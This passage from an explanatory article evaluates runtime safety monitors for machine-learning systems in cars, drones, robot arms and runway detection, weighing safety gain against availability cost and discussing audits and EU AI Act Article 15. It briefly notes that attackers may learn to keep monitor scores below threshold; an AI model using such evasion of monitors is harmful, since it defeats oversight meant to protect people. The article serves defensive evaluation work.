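| Model misplaces a cyclist | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model is right (four more decisions) | below 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Without a monitor, the average hazard is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 10, or 0.19. A threshold of 0.8 flags the first two decisions, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the first five.

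| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| False alarms | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Safety gain | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Residual hazard | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Availability cost | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At the higher threshold, slowing for the pedestrian removes 0.8 of hazard and slowing for the tree removes none, so the safety gain is 0.8 / 10. The lower threshold also catches the altered sign, which removes another 0.4, but slowing in front of the lorry adds 0.5. The safety gain therefore falls to 0.7 / 10, even though the car catches more errors. The simpler scoring would have given safety gains of 0.2 at the higher threshold and 0.3 at the lower one, so a designer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong threshold.

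### Scored by errors, then by accidents

Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system used a camera to detect the pedestrian. A monitor flagged poor image contrast and objects that appeared too suddenly, and any flag stopped the car. The team ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

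| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the problems with little downside when judged by detection errors, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. The simulated car never restarted after a stop, so one early false alarm ended the run. A car that could restart would lose much less driving time. The accident figures are also rough, since 15% of 53 runs is only about eight accidents.

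In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe. The safety gain was 0.805 when the team scored each rejection separately, but 0.108 when they scored the site where the drone would land. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous because there may not be another one nearby.

### When stopping costs more than failing

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford before it becomes worse than no monitor. They tested simulated robot arms that handle objects, and a flag made the robot stop, reset and start again. Their break-even false alarm rate is

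[p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × steps saved] / C_FA

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and c is the cost of one step. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, which here means a reset and a new attempt, minus the steps that the abandoned attempt no longer needs.

In one of the two main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress flagged 88% of these failures, saving an average of 87 steps each time. A step was equivalent to about 0.001 resets, and a false alarm to about 1.24 resets, so the monitor would break even at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The team had chosen the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. With the monitor, each completed task took the equivalent of about 0.08 more resets than without it.

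This was hard to see from standard measures of accuracy and timing, on which the real monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons. When compared on cost, none of them did better than having no monitor in any of 15 comparisons. One reason for the difference is that every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score based only on how long an attempt had lasted could separate failures from successes perfectly, even though it contained no information about what had gone wrong.

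A gentler response to flags, in which the robot paused, put down whatever it was holding and tried again from there, cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than using no monitor in the two main tests. One monitor slightly reduced costs in a test where 34% of attempts failed. This fits the formula, since a higher failure rate raises the break-even point.

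These failures only wasted time, so catching them was worth very little. If each failure also did damage equal to one reset, and stopping prevented that damage, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth having.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues applied the three measures to a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and compared three monitors.

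- The flight monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the designers intended.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and how varied the pixels are, and flags values that were rare in training.
- The feature monitor compares the model's internal features with those it produced for correct detections in training.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways from the public LARD collection, and none of these runways had appeared in training. The team counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

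| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Flight | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Flight and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, but availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

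The result looks weaker when compared with rejecting images at random. The three monitors together rejected about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would give a safety gain of about 0.082 and an availability cost of about 0.326, which is not much worse. Only the feature monitor was clearly selective. The model got about 38% of the images this monitor rejected wrong, compared with 20% of all images. The comparison slightly understates the value of the flight monitor, which is meant to stop the model from being used outside its intended range even when the model is right.

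The team then corrupted every image with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The flight monitor could not detect these changes, so the team tested only the other two. Adding the feature monitor to the image monitor helped little. Averaged over the 15 conditions, it raised the safety gain by about 0.013 and the availability cost by about 0.021. It had helped more on the original images, where adding it to the other two monitors raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.036.

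The image monitor's high safety gains on corrupted images also need careful interpretation. In five of the 15 conditions it rejected every image, which removes all the hazard by effectively switching the detector off. That may be right in thick fog if the pilots have another way to find the runway. But the study scored separate images instead of whole landings, so it does not show what the aircraft would have done next.

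### A monitor that rarely intervened

A small loss of availability can also be misleading. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules about when a car's object detector is unreliable. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, so a scene can partly belong to a category such as "overcast city street". Engineers can use the rules to decide where the detector should operate.

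The researchers compared it with four other monitors on images from ordinary driving. They first counted every missed object as an error, then only misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car ahead. The table gives safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC).

| Monitor | SG, all misses | RH, all misses | AC, all misses | SG, hazardous misses | RH, hazardous misses | AC, hazardous misses |
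|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues claim that their monitor increased safety more than the others while maintaining availability. The table supports only the claim about availability. In both tests, their fuzzy monitor had the smallest loss of availability but also the smallest safety gain. In the second test it gave up about 3% of operation and removed no hazard, so the car would have done better without it.

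The neural network shows the opposite problem. It caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by flagging more than three-quarters of the images.

The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, because the detector and the images are the same, but for all misses the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. Some rows may have used a different number of images, so small differences between monitors mean little. There were also very few hazardous misses, apparently about 13, and a monitor that caught none of them could still have a true catch rate of up to about 20%. The readable rules may well be useful to engineers, but these results do not show that the monitor makes the car safer.

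### Checking the system in service

When a system is in service, nobody knows the right answer for every input, as researchers do in a test. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend recording what the sensors capture, labelling it afterwards and repeating the evaluation regularly, because conditions change. An operator can do this in five steps, starting once the threshold has passed calibration.

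1. **Run the monitor silently.** It only logs the action that each flag would have triggered.
2. **Review a random sample of flags.** This gives an estimate of precision.
3. **Review a random sample of unflagged inputs.** This may turn up misses.
4. **Count appeals and overrides.** An override might be a driver pressing the accelerator to cancel braking, or a user switching back to the stronger model.
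5. **Record what each fallback led to.** For a car, this includes where it stopped and whether the vehicle behind had to brake hard. For a language model service, it includes whether the user got a usable answer and whether an agent left work half finished.

Running the monitor silently shows how often it would act, but not how people would respond or whether the fallback would work. If the action is mild, the operator can then act on a random half of the flags and compare outcomes with the other half. This would be irresponsible where ignoring a flag could kill someone, so carmakers have to replay recorded scenes in a simulator, with and without the intervention.

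A few hundred flags are usually enough to estimate precision. If 120 of 400 flagged inputs are real attacks, precision is about 30%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The sample has to come from all the flags, because reviewing only the highest scores would make the monitor look better than it is. Reviewers should also judge each input before they see its score.

The number of overrides is harder to interpret, because some drivers cancel correct interventions and many users put up with wrong ones. It is more useful for spotting changes, such as a doubling after a software update.

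The fifth step can reverse the verdict. Suppose a monitor makes cars slow down 2,000 times in a year, and 20 of those slowdowns are for signs that somebody had altered. If one in five of those signs would have caused a crash, the monitor prevented four crashes. But if the log also contains five similar crashes in which another vehicle hit a car that had slowed for a false alarm, the monitor caused one more crash than it prevented. An operator who recorded only the flags would report 20 attacks caught and miss the crashes the monitor caused.

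### Misses that reviewers will not find

Reviewing unflagged inputs can find missed attacks when attacks are common. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor misses a fifth of attacks, about one input in 5,000 is a missed attack. Reviewers who check 15,000 unflagged inputs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Finding the monitor's misses by checking inputs is infeasible when attacks are rare. If one input in a million is an attack and the monitor misses a fifth of attacks, only one input in five million is a missed attack.

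| Unflagged inputs reviewed | Chance of finding at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 18% |
| 15 million | 95% |

Reviewing 15 million inputs at one minute each would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Finding no misses in 10,000 inputs wouldn't be reassuring either, because the true frequency could still be up to about 300 per million, which would mean far more misses than there are attacks in total.

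Reviewers can find more misses by taking more of the sample from just below the threshold. If the tenth of unflagged inputs closest to the threshold contains half of the misses, each review there is five times as likely to find one as a review of a random unflagged input. But reviewers would still need about three million reviews, and they would be less likely to catch an attacker who had learned to keep the score low.

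Operators therefore have to stage attacks. If testers send 300 attacks through the system and it catches 240, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take 4.5 points. The result applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, and testers need to adapt their attacks to the monitor as a real attacker would. They should also test the complete route from input to fallback, including how long the response takes. Carmakers can do this on a closed track. Language model providers can use marked test accounts, so staged attacks don't count towards the figures for real traffic.

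Incident reports can reveal kinds of attack the testers never thought of. After a crash or a theft of data, investigators can look up the input and check whether the monitor flagged it and what the system did. However, they cannot calculate a catch rate from these reports, because successful attacks are much more likely to be discovered. Suppose a monitor catches and stops 80 of 100 attacks, and eight of the 20 it misses succeed. The incident file may then contain eight misses and no catches.

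### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article therefore does not require a fallback in every case.

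Its wording on attacks is stricter. Providers' technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. A provider that detected such attacks and did nothing would probably not meet this requirement. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

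Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false alarm rate, and it does not require providers to report how much a monitor reduces availability. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A provider could currently comply on paper with a monitor that makes the whole system less safe, if nobody had measured the monitor's effect on safety.

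The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products such as machinery and medical devices. A provider that sells a language model service for screening job applicants may have to comply, though using a language model does not by itself make a service high-risk.

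Article 15 will not apply directly to cars from either date. The Act lists vehicles among the products that have their own safety laws, and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few of its articles to them, not including Article 15. Manufacturers must instead get vehicles approved under separate EU rules before selling them, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains.

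The Act affects cars indirectly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* states that when the Commission writes detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". Those requirements include Article 15, which gives the Commission a reason to ask for attack detection and fail-safe plans in cars, but it can decide how much to ask for. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the amendment also narrows "safety component" to AI that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. A monitor that can trigger emergency braking would presumably still qualify.

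### Records to ask for

A regulator, a customer or an engineer from another team can check an operator's claims only if the operator has kept the evidence.

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, monitor, threshold and fallback, with dates | Whether the test results belong to the versions now in service |
| False alarm rates on real traffic, with their units | Whether some groups of users or driving conditions have much higher rates |
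| Flags, with the score, the action, the delay and the outcome | Whether the action came in time and whether it caused harm |
| Samples that people reviewed, including unflagged inputs | Whether the operator chose them at random, and how often reviewers disagreed |
| Staged attacks, including the successful ones | Whether the testers knew how the monitor worked |
| Incidents, appeals and overrides | What the operator changed as a result |
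| Estimates of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost | Which harms the operator assumed, and whether the conclusion survives doubling or halving them |

A certificate is a poor substitute for these records, as the narrow US tests for false braking show.

The reviewer should also trace 20 randomly chosen flagged inputs to their outcomes. If the operator cannot say what happened in most of these cases, it cannot have measured the harm its fallbacks cause, so it is guessing when it reports a safety gain.
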